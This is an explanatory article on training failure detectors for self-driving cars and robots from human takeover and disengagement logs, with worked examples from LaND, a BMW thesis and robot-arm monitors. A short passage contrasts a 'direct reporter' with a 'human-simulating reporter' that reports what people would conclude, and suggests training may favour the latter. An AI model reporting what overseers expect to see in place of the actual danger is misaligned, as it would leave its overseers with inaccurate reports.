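# Human takeovers and disengagements as training labels for impending harm

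## What a takeover is and how it becomes a training label

A takeover happens when a person supervising an autonomous system takes control from it. This person, the overseer, may be the safety driver or test driver in a self-driving test car, or an operator with a remote control beside a delivery robot or robot arm. Developers have long counted takeovers to measure how well a system works, and some now also use the records as training data. They reason that the moments just before a person took over are examples of impending trouble, so a model that learns to recognise such moments could warn of harm before it happens. Test driving produces a lot of data for this. Companies with California testing permits drove more than 9 million miles on public roads in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test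 Miles* (2026).

### From the steering wheel to the log

At 7:16 on the morning of 19 October 2018, a Waymo minivan was driving itself along El Camino Real in Mountain View, California, at about 21 miles per hour. A car in the lane to its left began moving into the minivan's lane to get around a box truck. The test driver took manual control and started to change into the lane on the right. A motorcycle behind the minivan, traveling at about 28 miles per hour, had just entered that lane to overtake, and it collided with the minivan's right rear corner. The rider reported injuries and went to hospital. Waymo wrote in its *Report of Traffic Collision Involving an Autonomous Vehicle* (2018) that the driver had taken control "out of an abundance of caution", and it ticked the box for "Conventional Mode" because a human was driving by the time of the impact.

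Until the collision, this was an ordinary takeover. The driver saw something he did not like and acted, and the car left self-driving mode. Engineers call any switch from autonomous to manual mode a disengagement, whether a person starts it or the system does, for instance after detecting a fault in its own hardware. *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, in the California Code of Regulations, covered both kinds and required manufacturers to name the party that initiated each one. The state has since dropped that rule, as California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains. Anyone who trains on the records needs to know who initiated each disengagement, because one started by the system reflects its self-diagnosis, while a takeover reflects a person's judgement. A dataset that mixes them gives two different causes the same label.

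The log of a takeover can be very small. In *LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020), a sidewalk robot learned from the takeovers of a person who followed it with a remote control. The person switched off its autonomy when it hit something or left the sidewalk for the street or a driveway, or was about to do either. Every half metre, the robot saved a row with a camera image, the steering command, and a single bit for whether autonomy was off. Over 17.4 kilometres, this produced 34,800 rows and 1,926 disengagements.

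Cars record far more. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) released data on 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers of ordinary cars with driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while the driver supervises. Each clip covers the 10 seconds before the switch to manual driving and the 10 seconds after. The sensor record consists of front video, lane lines, and the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead. Other files hold the planned action (the automation's target acceleration and path) and the executed action (what the pedals, steering and vehicle did). The two can diverge suddenly at a takeover. In the El Camino Real takeover, the vehicle moved into the right-hand lane, but Waymo later said the software would have kept it in its original lane.

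The logged time of a takeover can be later than the driver's first action, and later still than the start of the trouble. Among the takeovers that involved braking or steering, Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% the driver was already pressing the brake or turning the wheel while the assistance was still on. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, which hardly matters for most purposes. The delay between the start of the trouble and the driver's first movement is longer and less certain, and no pedal sensor can measure it. For this reason, *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark of robot failures, does not use the takeover time. Instead, an annotator marks an interval from the earliest frame at which a failure may have begun to the frame by which it has certainly happened. This requires human labour, and one person made all 756 annotation records, so agreement between annotators cannot be checked.

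The stated reason for a takeover is the weakest part of the record. In the 2018 California reports, according to Automotive Fleet, Waymo attributed many disengagements to an unwanted manoeuvre by the vehicle, whereas Apple gave explanations as brief as "manual takeover". U.S. DOT's *Understanding Safety Challenges of Vehicles Equipped with ADS* (2024) had to build its typology of causes from the testers' descriptions alone. The files that Wang and Zhou list contain no statement from the driver, so their reviewers watched the video and excluded cases they could not interpret, as well as those in which the driver had only wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light. This left 6,206 of the 16,446 cases.

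This sorting determines what the label means. When a driver brakes for a red light that the assistance cannot handle, the filter discards the event as routine, even though the braking may well have prevented a crash.

### From the log to the label

To make takeover labels, a developer picks a window of *w* seconds and goes through the log, labelling each moment of autonomous driving positive if a takeover happened then or within the next *w* seconds, and negative otherwise. The period when the human has control needs separate treatment because the actions in it are not the system's. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) recommend that datasets keep the segments before, during and after an intervention apart, so that nobody mistakes the human's corrections for the robot's behaviour.

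Suppose a car logs ten rows per second during ten minutes of autonomous driving that end in one takeover. A six-second window before the takeover makes 60 of the 6,000 rows positive. Shortening the window to two seconds leaves 20 positive rows and relabels the other 40 as examples of nothing being wrong, although their images are the same.

A six-second window covers about 56 metres of driving at 21 miles per hour. If the car on the left at El Camino Real began its move two seconds before the driver reacted (Waymo's report gives no figure), the window would include four seconds of ordinary traffic and label them as signs of impending harm. That may be a mistake. A shorter window would give cleaner positive examples but less warning. The developer may want the longer window because a truck blocking two lanes is a good reason to expect somebody to swerve, and a model can learn such early cues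 only if the window includes them.

A third option is to admit ignorance about the middle stretch. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, trained a failure detector for a two-armed robot that assembles sandwiches, partly on labels from the workstation's intervention flag, a signal that is on whenever the operator has control. They regarded the raw flag as a lagging indicator, because the operator reacts some time after the action that caused the problem. So they started the positive label 1.5 seconds before each takeover and left the run-up, from 5 seconds to 1.5 seconds before it, out of the detector's training loss. These rules treat the same moments quite differently:

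| Time before the takeover | Six-second window | Two-second window | Sa and colleagues' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 seconds | negative | negative | negative |
| 5.5 seconds | positive | negative | negative |
| 3 seconds | positive | negative | left out |
| 1 second | positive | positive | positive |

The window also affects how a finished model scores. An alert three seconds before a takeover counts as correct under the six-second rule but as a false alarm under the two-second rule. Two developers could therefore report different precision (the share of alerts that were correct) for the same model on the same drive without either making an error.

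Kahn and colleagues trained a network that takes the current image and the next several steering commands and outputs a probability of disengagement for each step in that window. The robot can then compare possible command sequences and choose the one whose probabilities have the lowest sum. Because disengagements are rare, the researchers filled half of each training batch with sequences that end in one. This rebalancing helps the network learn, but the outputs are then better for ranking situations than for measuring risk. An output of 0.5, for example, does not mean that a takeover follows half the time.

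The overseer doesn't have to be human. In *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), an expert driving program runs in the background and takes over whenever one of several preset conditions holds. The frames from before each takeover go into a separate dataset. The label's meaning is clear in this case because the conditions for a takeover are written down, which they aren't when the overseer is human.

### Danger and alarm

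Two probabilities help to say what is at issue. Danger is the probability that harm would follow if the autonomous system kept control:

danger = P(harm | scene, the system keeps control)

Alarm is the overseer's own judgement, from what they can see, that it is time to take control. In a log it appears as a probability of acting:

alarm = P(takeover | scene, this overseer)

"Scene" here means the whole physical situation, including anything the overseer has not noticed. Danger depends on the whole scene and on how the system would respond to it. The overseer's alarm depends on what they perceive and varies from person to person, so a nervous driver and a relaxed one can feel different levels of alarm at the same danger.

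A log of takeovers is more direct evidence of alarm than of danger, because it records when people took control but not what would have happened if they hadn't. The log shows what followed under the system's control only where nobody intervened, so this information is missing for exactly the moments labeled positive.

The injury on El Camino Real followed from the driver's own lane change, but the log would show a takeover and then an injury a moment later, and a careless reader could take the injury as proof that he had been right to worry. Judging danger in the defined sense requires a counterfactual replay, a simulation of what the autonomous system would have done had the overseer not taken over. Waymo ran one, and *The very human challenge of safe driving* (2018), a post by its chief executive, reports that the software had been tracking both the merging car and the motorcycle and would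 have slowed down, shifted slightly within its lane and avoided a collision. The driver had reacted to what he thought would be a collision and had not seen the motorcycle. If the replay is right, alarm was high and danger was low. However, this is a company's finding in favour of its own product, and the post does not describe how the simulation modelled the other road users.

With enough data and no rebalancing, the standard training loss pushes a model's output towards the frequency of takeovers among moments with the same inputs, averaged over the overseers in the log. The output therefore estimates how likely overseers are to be alarmed enough to take over. It also estimates danger if overseers tend to take over when danger is high and leave the system alone when it is low, but how far they do so is an empirical question.

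Testing a detector on more takeovers cannot show whether it predicts accidents or only the operator's worry. When Sa and colleagues added intervention labels to their manual annotations, average precision (a summary of precision across all alert thresholds, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.38 to 0.82 on held-out episodes. They caution that the held-out labels also came from interventions, so the score measures agreement with where the operator stepped in. In 95% of cases the detector gave an alert before the operator reacted, which is useful in practice but doesn't show which of the two it predicted.

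The same distinction applies to reporters, which are models trained to use a system's inputs, internal states or predicted future to report whether harm is coming. A direct reporter's answer depends on the danger itself. If Waymo's replay is correct, a direct reporter on El Camino Real would not have reported danger from the merging car. In other scenes, it would report a hazard that no one in the vehicle could see.

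A human-simulating reporter answers with what a human observer would conclude. The driver's reaction suggests it would have warned about the merging car. Wherever people see everything that matters and judge it well, the two reporters give the same answer, so takeover labels cannot be used to tell them apart. There is an argument that training may favour the human-simulating one.

### Three views of what the label means

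On one view, a takeover marks danger. The work of Kahn and colleagues fits this view. Their overseer switched the robot off when it was in a failure mode or approaching one, so a robot that learns to avoid being switched off learns to stay on the sidewalk. People make mistakes, but on this view their takeovers still measure danger, with noise, and more data should average much of that noise away.

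A rival view holds that a takeover shows only that the overseer was alarmed. Sa and colleagues describe a takeover as beginning when the operator judged the state to be bad, and such judgements can be systematically wrong. If every driver overlooks motorcycles coming up from behind, the labels will not include that danger, however many takeovers are collected.

The label may also have little to do with harm. On one view, people take over because they think the robot's policy (the rule by which it chooses its actions) is doing the job badly. *Q-OIL* (2026) gives this view some support. Eight participants supervised a simulated robot on three tasks while it was learning, and the robot was making less progress just before their takeovers than at other times. The participants were mainly helping a robot that had got stuck, rather than preventing accidents.

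All three views agree about a robot that is about to roll off the kerb into traffic. They differ about an arm that hovers uselessly above a bin of lettuce, and about a merging car that frightens the driver but the software would have handled.

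## The view that a takeover marks danger

The simplest interpretation of a takeover is that the system was about to cause harm and the overseer prevented it. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems* (Kuhn, 2022), a doctoral thesis from a joint project of the Technical University of Munich and BMW, gives a practical argument for training on that interpretation. Kuhn writes that automated test vehicles very rarely crash, largely because safety drivers step in first, so developers have almost no crashes for training a model to recognise trouble. Disengagements are much more common, and Kuhn regards them as the closest available substitute for safety-critical failures.

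Takeover labels also cost nothing extra. A company has to pay people to label driving video by hand, but the safety driver is already in the car and in effect labels the scene as a failure by taking the wheel. Kuhn considers manual disengagements more safety-critical than automatic ones, because the car had not reacted to the problem and would have carried on. Kahn and colleagues also like that takeovers implicitly define the robot's task, so nobody has to specify it.

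Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, object to failure detectors that learn from recorded failures, because training them requires letting the robot fail. In a deployed system, such a failure could be catastrophic. An overseer normally takes over before the robot fails, so the log contains the run-up to a failure without the damage.

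This works only if overseers are good at detecting danger. Most of their takeovers must come when harm would otherwise have followed (precision), and they must take over at most such moments (recall). Kuhn grants that precision is imperfect, since some disengagements would not have led to a crash without intervention. He also notes that test vehicles still have accidents with safety drivers on board, so recall is imperfect too. Still, a trained driver who is watching the road should do far better than chance, and imperfect labels can be useful for training, though how useful depends a lot on the task.

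### Learning to stay on the sidewalk

The clearest success is LaND, the system that Kahn and colleagues built. For a plan of *H* steering commands, its network's predictions take this form:

f(image, command 1, …, command H) → p₁, …, p_H

Each p_h is the predicted probability that the robot's autonomy will be off at step *h*. A standard image network processes the image, and its output sets the initial memory of a recurrent network. The recurrent network then processes the commands one at a time and outputs a probability after each. The commands matter because the same view of a sidewalk can be safe if the robot goes straight and unsafe if it turns towards the street. A model that received only the image could raise an alert but could not help choose a direction.

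Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, summed over all steps of all training sequences:

loss = −Σ [ d_h log p_h + (1 − d_h) log(1 − p_h) ]

Here d_h is 1 if autonomy was off at step *h* and 0 if it was on. When autonomy was off, a prediction of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a confidently wrong prediction of 0.1 adds about 2.3.

Sequences that end in a disengagement, which fill half of each training batch, can have fewer than *H* usable steps. If *H* is 8 and the person disengages the robot at the third step, only three steps are usable, because the person then steers the robot back onto the sidewalk. Kahn and colleagues fill the other five with steering commands drawn at random from the dataset and label all five as disengaged. In effect, they assume that once the robot is in trouble, no steering command will get it out. This assumption is crude, but it lets the network train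 on images taken just before a disengagement and makes every training sequence as long as the ones the planner will use.

The planner compares command sequences by a cost that adds a goal term to these probabilities:

cost = Σ [ p_h + α (command_h − goal heading)² ]

The second term steers the robot towards a chosen direction, such as left at a junction. The test sidewalks had no junctions, so the researchers set α to 0, which left avoiding disengagement as the robot's only objective. Because of the padding, a disengagement at the first of eight steps counts eight times in the sum, while one at the last step counts once. Minimising the sum therefore means staying engaged for as long as possible. The planner samples thousands of candidate sequences, shifts its search towards those with lower sums, executes the first command, and plans again from the next image.

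A search over thousands of candidates will sometimes find a command that the network wrongly rates as safe. More supervised driving can correct this. LaND alternates between driving and retraining, so when such a command takes the robot into a driveway, the disengagement goes into the next training set. Kahn and colleagues recommend collecting data with LaND's own controller, because the disengagements then come from that controller's failure modes.

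In the six hours of training data, the overseer switched the robot off about once every 9 metres. On 2.3 km of sidewalk that was new to the robot, LaND averaged 87.5 metres before a disengagement. Behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to copy recorded steering, averaged 13.4 metres, and an earlier reinforcement learning method averaged 2.0. A third of LaND's runs went further than 50 metres and one went further than 400, while no run by either of the other methods passed 50.

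The comparison with cloning suggests that the moments around a takeover contain a lot of useful information. The researchers left everything within 2 metres of a disengagement out of the cloning training set, presumably because they did not want a policy to copy the steering that led into the street. LaND learned from those stretches. But the reinforcement learning method had the same signal as LaND, since it received a penalty for every disengagement, and it still did worst of all, so having the right label is not enough to produce a good policy. The researchers also say they could not replicate either rival method perfectly.

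In another experiment, the robot drove 1.3 km of new sidewalk and averaged 101.2 metres between disengagements. After further training on the data from that drive, it averaged 218.3 metres on the same sidewalk, so disengagements fell from about 13 to about 6. This shows that the robot can correct its mistakes on a route it has trained on, but it is weaker evidence that the robot improves everywhere.

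LaND works partly because its overseer had an easy job. Three failures called for a takeover (a collision, entering the street, or entering a driveway), and a person walking nearby can see all of them. The overseer will rarely take over without danger or miss a danger that is there, so a model that predicts takeovers will mostly predict danger too. Some judgement remains, because the person could also act when the robot was only approaching a failure. The rule for takeovers also determines what counts as harm. Rolling into an empty driveway gets the same label as hitting a parked bicycle, while forcing a pedestrian to step aside gets no label.

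### Predicting disengagements on test drives near Munich

Road traffic is a harder case. Kuhn used six months of drives by BMW development vehicles on city streets and highways, in snow, rain, fog and sun. He extracted 2,549 disengagements from terabytes of recordings, and 2,624 in a later version with another month of driving. These include takeovers by the safety driver and disengagements that the car's safety system triggered. He used the ten seconds before each disengagement as an example of failure, and an equal number of randomly chosen ten-second sequences of undisturbed driving as examples of success.

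Kuhn calls his approach introspection. A separate model learns from a system's past failures and estimates whether the present situation resembles them. It has no access to how the system works inside. He credits the idea to earlier research on autonomous drones, where the failures were crashes. In the BMW data, disengagements take the place of crashes.

Kuhn trained three classifiers on different inputs. One uses the car's speed, steering angle, forward and sideways acceleration, and rate of turn. Another uses camera images. To make moving objects stand out, he subtracted frames taken one second apart, so an unchanging road appears dark and a car cutting in appears bright. The third uses the path the car plans for the next three seconds, which the software recalculates ten times a second. If successive plans keep conflicting, the car may be facing something it cannot handle, even while it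 is still driving straight. A combined model averages the three failure probabilities.

| Input | Accuracy on test sequences |
|---|---|
| Car's motion | 78.8% |
| Planned paths | 79.6% |
| Camera images | 85.1% |
| All three combined | 89.1% |

Each classifier needs three seconds of data, so in a ten-second sequence it makes its first prediction seven seconds before the disengagement. Even then, the combined model correctly predicted over 86% of disengagements, with a false-positive rate below 15%. Early warning matters because an inattentive driver can need up to 40 seconds to regain full control, according to a simulator study that Kuhn cites.

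These are good results, but half the test cases were failures, which are rarer in real driving. Suppose 1% of ten-second stretches end in a disengagement. In 10,000 stretches, the model would catch 86 of the 100 disengagements. At a false-positive rate of 15%, it would also raise an alert in 1,485 of the other 9,900 stretches, so only about one alert in eighteen would be correct. A developer could raise the alert threshold to reduce false alarms, but the model would then miss more disengagements.

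On average, the car was slower in the failure sequences than in the success sequences, and it slowed further in the last three seconds. Kuhn found that the motion classifier relied on this difference. It typically misclassified successes at unusually low speed and failures at unusually high speed. Low speed may accompany danger, but cars also slow down for busy junctions, roadworks and traffic jams. Since the success sequences were a random sample of all undisturbed driving, some of the classifiers' accuracy probably comes from telling difficult places apart from easy ones.

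This is especially likely seven seconds ahead. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers almost 100 metres in that time, and the vehicle or pedestrian that causes the trouble may not yet be in view. Kuhn accepts that some failures are effectively random, as when a pedestrian suddenly steps into the road, and that the surroundings then give only a general indication of the risk. A model that recognises risky places but cannot foresee a particular accident can still be valuable, since a safety driver may want to be more alert at a complicated junction.

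The disengagements are a mixed group. In one of Kuhn's examples, a car cuts in from the right at an intersection at the last second. In another, the test vehicle keeps planning to move left but never does, its planned turns get sharper, and the safety driver takes over when it finally plans to stop. The first scene may well have been dangerous, while the second looks more like a car that had got stuck. Both have the label "failure", and nothing in the training data distinguishes them.

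Pooling automatic and manual disengagements puts still more kinds of event under one label. The car's safety system can switch the automation off when, for instance, another vehicle is too close or confidence in a detected object is too low. A model trained to predict these automatic disengagements learns a threshold that engineers chose, and a single accuracy figure for the pooled data does not show how well the model predicts either type.

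Kuhn also compared his image classifiers with two methods that do not learn from disengagements. Both use networks trained to predict steering angles from successful driving. One treats a large gap between the network's steering and the car's as a sign of failure, and the other measures how much five such networks disagree. Their accuracies were 56.6% and 63.1%, against 83.6% for his best image classifier in that comparison. Training on disengagements therefore helped predict disengagements. But the test also used disengagements to define failure, so it does not show which method best predicts harm. If the networks disagreed while the safety driver was satisfied with the car's driving, the test counted a false alarm, even if the driver had misjudged the situation.

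### A robot arm that simulates its next steps

LaND predicts whether steering commands will lead to a disengagement, but not what the robot will encounter on the way. Liu and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin built a monitor that adds this intermediate prediction. It extends Sirius, their earlier system, in which a person supervises a robot arm and corrects it when necessary, and the robot learns from the corrections. The monitor is meant to call for the person's attention only when something is about to go wrong, so that they don't have to watch all the time.

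An encoder compresses the camera images and the arm's position readings into a short list of numbers, called a latent state. A dynamics model predicts the next latent state from recent ones and the current action. The robot's policy also uses latent states as input, so the system can simulate the future by alternating between the policy and the dynamics model. The policy outputs an action, the dynamics model predicts the result, and the cycle repeats for ten steps. The dynamics model includes a random element, so simulations can differ, and the monitor generates 200 of them at a time.

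A failure classifier then scores the simulated states. To train it, the researchers label the states just before each human takeover as failures, the states during a takeover as a separate class, and all other states in which the robot controls the arm as normal. They chose three classes over two because failures and takeovers often involve similar states, and separating them made the classifier more accurate.

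The monitor first checks whether a predicted state is too far from anything in the original human demonstrations. If so, the state counts as unfamiliar. Otherwise, the classifier decides whether it looks like a failure. To reduce false alarms, the monitor issues a failure warning only if at least five of the last ten states were flagged. The person then starts watching and decides whether to intervene.

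Liu and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated tasks and two tasks with a real arm, over three rounds of deployment. In the first round, a person watched everything to provide the initial labels. The main comparison was with ThriftyDAgger, which requests help when several copies of the policy disagree or when a separately learned estimate of risk is high. ThriftyDAgger must collect failures from the robot's own runs to learn that estimate. The researchers kept the number of interventions consistent across the methods. The success rates below are from the third round. Overlap is the number of time steps that both the detector and the human marked as failure, divided by the number that either marked, so 1 would be perfect agreement.

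| Task | Success, new monitor | Success, ThriftyDAgger | Overlap with human, new monitor | Overlap with human, ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly (simulated) | 100% | 88.1% | 0.279 | 0.153 |
| Threading (simulated) | 98.7% | 77.5% | 0.317 | 0.044 |
| Coffee pod packing (real) | 92.5% | 57.5% | 0.205 | 0.089 |
| Gear assembly (real) | 82.9% | 70.0% | 0.255 | 0.197 |

The overlap scores are higher than those of the rival methods but low in absolute terms. If the detector and the human each marked a stretch of the same length, a score of 0.279 would mean that about 44% of each stretch overlapped the other. Some of the shortfall may be harmless, because a detector that warns a second early loses overlap but may be more useful.

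The success rates are more interesting, since whether a nut ends up on its peg does not depend on anyone's alarm. With similar amounts of human help, the robot with the new monitor completed more tasks, which suggests that it called for help at better moments. But the success rates measure the human and robot together. Gao and colleagues recommend counting any task completed after an intervention as assisted, even if the robot finishes it alone, and the success rates here include such tasks. The policy was also learning from round to round, so a higher rate may reflect better corrections as well as better alerts.

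The check for unfamiliar states, which uses demonstrations rather than takeovers, also contributed. Performance fell in the two simulated tasks when Liu and colleagues removed either that check or the failure classifier, so takeover labels account for only part of the results. Because only one person supervised each task, the experiments cannot show whether a classifier trained on one person's interventions would suit another.

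Failures can also go unlabeled if a person watches only when the monitor raises an alert. If the robot is about to drop a coffee pod and the monitor raises no alert, nobody is watching to intervene. The log then has no failure label for a case the monitor missed, where a label would be most useful. In later rounds, the labels come only from situations the monitor already flagged. A developer could reduce the problem by having someone watch a random sample of unflagged runs.

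### Training and testing on the same signal

The overlap scores of Liu and colleagues, the accuracies in Kuhn's thesis and LaND's distances all judge results against takeovers, or disengagements that include them, which also supply the training labels. Researchers usually test on data that the model has not seen, which guards against memorising but does not help if the test labels are wrong in the same way as the training labels.

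In a made-up example, a log contains 1,000 moments, and at 50 of them harm would have followed if the system had kept control. The overseer took over 60 times, at 40 of the 50 dangerous moments and at 20 others that looked bad but were harmless. One detector flags exactly the moments when the overseer took over, and another flags exactly the 50 dangerous moments.

| Detector | Precision and recall against takeovers | Precision and recall against harm |
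|---|---|---|
| Matches the overseer | 100%, 100% | 67%, 80% |
| Matches the danger | 80%, 67% | 100%, 100% |

A developer who tests only against takeovers will choose the detector that matches the overseer over the one that is always right about danger. The test penalises the second detector ten times for flagging hazards that the overseer missed and 20 times for raising no alarm when the overseer took over needlessly. Once a model is good enough for the overseer's errors to matter, improving its score on this test can therefore make it worse at predicting harm. For a poor model, learning to match the overseer will still make it much better at predicting harm.

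This problem is not very serious for LaND. The overseer's rule was simple and the failures were visible, so distance to disengagement is close to distance to failure. The paper also includes side-by-side scenes with a parked bicycle, dense foliage, sun glare and sharp turns, where LaND gets through and behavioural cloning crashes. Those crashes do not depend on the overseer's judgement. But the paper gives no separate count of collisions or departures from the sidewalk, which would have been easy to collect and would have removed most of the doubt. A score based on disengagements can also improve because the overseer has become more tolerant, and as Gao and colleagues point out, fewer interventions do not mean progress if failures have increased.

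Kuhn's safety drivers took over whenever they considered a situation too dangerous or too complex. That standard is much looser than LaND's three failures, so his disengagements are a less reliable sign of danger. He tested the models only against disengagements. The 89.1% is therefore an accuracy at predicting disengagements, and treating it as an accuracy at predicting danger means assuming that a disengagement marks danger, which Kuhn himself says is not always true. A sample of counterfactual replays, like the one Waymo ran after its collision in Mountain View, could have shown how many of the disengagements had prevented harm.

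Liu and colleagues describe the states before an intervention as reflecting the person's real-time judgement, and they present their overlap test as a measure of how well a detector captures human risk assessment. The test is sound for that purpose, but it doesn't measure danger. Their success rates do use an outside standard, and are the best evidence among the three that takeover labels can help with something beyond predicting takeovers. However, the researchers chose slow manipulation tasks in which a person can easily repair a mistake, so failure usually meant an unfinished task rather than harm.

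Takeovers are not an independent check on a model that learned from takeovers, even if no better standard was available. Crashes are too rare to test on, and it would be perverse to wait for more of them, but that is a reason to look for other outside measures, such as replays, near-collisions with a fixed definition, or finished tasks.

### What later systems changed

Work from 2025 and 2026 still uses takeovers as labels that need no extra annotation, but tends to trust them less. Sa and colleagues, for example, looked for evidence beyond agreement with the operator in their work on a sandwich-making robot. With takeovers added to their manual annotations, the system had flagged 95% of mistakes before the operator reacted, up from 35%, and the typical warning time had doubled to 2.4 seconds, at the same rate of false alarms.

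They then used the detector's output to change how much weight the robot's own actions received in further training (such weighting is explained under the view of takeovers as verdicts on the policy). The robot completed 17 out of 20 sandwiches, against 14 out of 20 for a version that used only the raw takeover flag. That is encouraging, but with so few sandwiches the difference could easily be chance, as the researchers acknowledge. A clearer sign was that the robot stopped picking up ingredients it had already placed, though the comparison version had done this only four times.

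Their study also weakens the claim that takeovers come before the harm. The detector warned before the operator reacted, yet Sa and colleagues report that its predictions lag the true failure by several seconds, so the operator must have reacted even later. At a sandwich station, a late reaction wastes only some lettuce. The argument that an overseer steps in before the damage applies best where trouble builds up visibly, as when a robot drifts towards the street, and less well where the mistake is over in a moment.

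Other researchers no longer assume that every takeover means the same thing. Gao and colleagues distinguish protective withdrawals, in which a person gets the robot out of harm's way, from demonstrations of how to recover a task. They argue that the two provide different learning signals and that datasets should record the intent behind each intervention. If the BMW recordings had included this information, Kuhn could have separated the case where a car cut in from the case where the vehicle gave up on its manoeuvre. *DRARL* (2025), a method for improving driving policies, looks for the reason behind each disengagement in behaviour that the policy has seldom encountered.

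*FailPoint-X* takes the most demanding approach. Its annotators mark when a robot's failure began, or answer that there was no clear failure or that the images are insufficient to decide. Only a confirmed failure receives a time interval and one of eight failure types, and a coordinator then decides whether it enters the dataset. A takeover can therefore be recorded as involving no clear failure. However, someone has to review every case, which removes much of the appeal of using takeovers as labels.

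## The view that a takeover marks the overseer's alarm

A takeover log records a person's decision to intervene. The person has to notice something, expect it to turn out badly and decide that it is bad enough to act on. Anything that changes this decision, such as the person's instructions or experience, changes the label too, even if the danger stays the same. Treating takeovers as markers of danger makes a takeover with no clear failure behind it an error in the data, even though it accurately records the person's decision.

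In December 2015 Google, whose self-driving project later became Waymo, filed its *Report on Disengagements of Autonomous Mode* with the California DMV. Google wrote that its test drivers erred on the side of caution and took control if they had "any doubt about the safety of continuing in autonomous mode", whether the doubt concerned the car itself or a nearby vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian. Drivers also took over for reasons that had little to do with safety, such as a more comfortable ride or smoother traffic flow.

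This is a sensible rule for drivers, because a needless takeover loses only a little testing, while failing to take over may kill someone. Suppose a crash is 10,000 times as bad as a needless takeover, and taking over always prevents the crash. A driver who wants to minimise the expected loss should then take over whenever the probability of a crash is above about 1 in 10,000. Even a driver who judged every probability correctly would take over in many scenes where harm was very unlikely, and all of those scenes would count as positives in the log.

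Google had many thousands of disengagements a year and regarded the vast majority as routine, not as safety events. The state required reports only of disengagements that followed a detected failure or were needed for safe operation, so someone had to decide afterwards which ones qualified. Even among the driver-initiated disengagements that Google reported, its simulator replays showed that only a minority would have ended in contact. A developer who trains on the raw log also trains on the routine disengagements.

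### From seeing to acting

To take over from a car approaching a parked van, an overseer has to see the van, predict where the car will be in the next few seconds, compare the risk she feels with the risk she will tolerate, and move her hands or feet. A difference at any of these steps can change the label even if the scene is the same. If she is checking a mirror and doesn't see the van, she won't take over. If she doesn't know that the software leaves plenty of room around parked vehicles, she may predict a scrape and take over needlessly.

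Research on ordinary driving offers a theory of the middle steps. In the 1970s, Näätänen and Summala proposed that drivers do not try to minimise risk. They correct their driving only when the risk they perceive exceeds a personal threshold, and perceived risk is the subjective probability of an event multiplied by its consequence. Kolekar, de Winter and Abbink (2020), in *Human-like driving behaviour emerges from a risk-based driver model*, turned this into a formula:

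perceived risk = Σ cost(x, y) × belief(x, y)

The sum runs over a grid of points on and around the road. The cost is how bad it would be to end up at a point, for instance 0 for the road, 500 for the ground beside it and 5,000 for a parked car. The belief, which the researchers call the driver's risk field, represents the driver's sense of how likely the car is to be at that point within the next few seconds:

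belief = a × exp(−d² / 2σ²)

a = p (s − v t)²

σ = (m + k|δ|) s + c

*s* is the distance ahead along the path the car will follow if its steering angle δ stays constant, and *d* is the sideways distance from that path. The speed is *v*, and *t* is how many seconds ahead the driver looks. The remaining letters are constants, with separate values of *k* for the inside and outside of a bend. The field is highest at the car, falls to zero at a distance of *v t*, and widens when the driver turns the wheel.

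With *p* at 0.04 and *t* at 3 seconds, a car travelling at 10 metres per second has a field that reaches 30 metres ahead, with a height of 0.04 × 30² = 36 at the car. At 15 metres per second, the field reaches 45 metres and its height at the car is 81. A van 40 metres ahead therefore adds to the perceived risk only at the higher speed.

Kolekar and colleagues combined the field with a simulated driver who aims for a desired speed and steers or slows down only when the sum passes a threshold. They set the constants using data from one 25-year-old volunteer in a driving simulator, then compared the results with published findings on seven kinds of situation, including curves, overtaking and oncoming traffic. The simulated driver behaved much like the people in those studies, though those people were driving rather than supervising.

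The formula does not account for the automation. It projects the car's present course forward, so a car whose software is about to brake gets the same score as one whose software has not detected the obstacle, although the second car is in much more danger. If overseers judge automated cars in roughly this way, they will often take over when the software would have handled the situation. The formula also leaves out the first step, seeing, because it uses a map of the scene and assumes the driver has noticed everything on it.

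Kolekar, Petermeijer and colleagues (2021), in *A risk field-based metric correlates with driver's perceived risk*, tested the formula on people supervising a real automated car. Eight certified Nissan test drivers each rode 12 laps of a test track, saying aloud how they felt about the car's driving and taking over when they wanted to. The researchers divided the track into nine curves, a straight section with a van parked just outside the lane, and two intersections. They marked a section as risky if the driver took over or made a comment such as "scary" or "close to the curb". They then compared how often sections were marked risky with the highest risk the formula gave for them.

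The match was very close in the curves (r² = 0.98, where 1 is perfect) and looser at the van (0.59). These figures make the formula look more accurate than it is, because they measure how well a smooth curve fits averages over many laps. Predicting a single driver's takeover would be much harder. The study also pooled comments with takeovers, so it measures felt risk better than it explains takeovers.

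At the intersections, five of the eight drivers called the situation risky or took over when the calculated risk was low. Kolekar and colleagues think this happened because people slow down at intersections in anticipation of traffic, while the formula counts only physical objects. Every obstacle on this track was stationary, so the drivers' unease probably came from what they had learned at other intersections. The videos also showed drivers holding their hands near the wheel, presumably when they felt at risk. A log that records only who has control would omit this, so takeovers are an incomplete record even of drivers' worry.

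There is also some evidence that drivers compare the automation's driving with how a person would drive. Wang and Zhou measured looming, the speed at which a car is closing on the vehicle ahead divided by the gap between them. They fitted a model of human braking to 822 cases in which a driver had taken over and kept following the same vehicle, then used it to simulate what a human would have done during the last second of assisted driving. They defined excess looming as the amount by which the actual looming exceeded the simulated looming.

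Suppose a car is closing at 5 metres per second on a vehicle 50 metres ahead, so its looming is 0.10 per second. If the simulated human would have braked enough to reduce this to 0.08, the excess is 0.02. In 1,887 episodes of closing on another vehicle, 308 of which ended in a disengagement, each 0.01 of excess raised the odds of disengagement in the next quarter-second by about 20%, after allowing for the looming itself. The excess of 0.02 in the example would raise the odds by about 44%.

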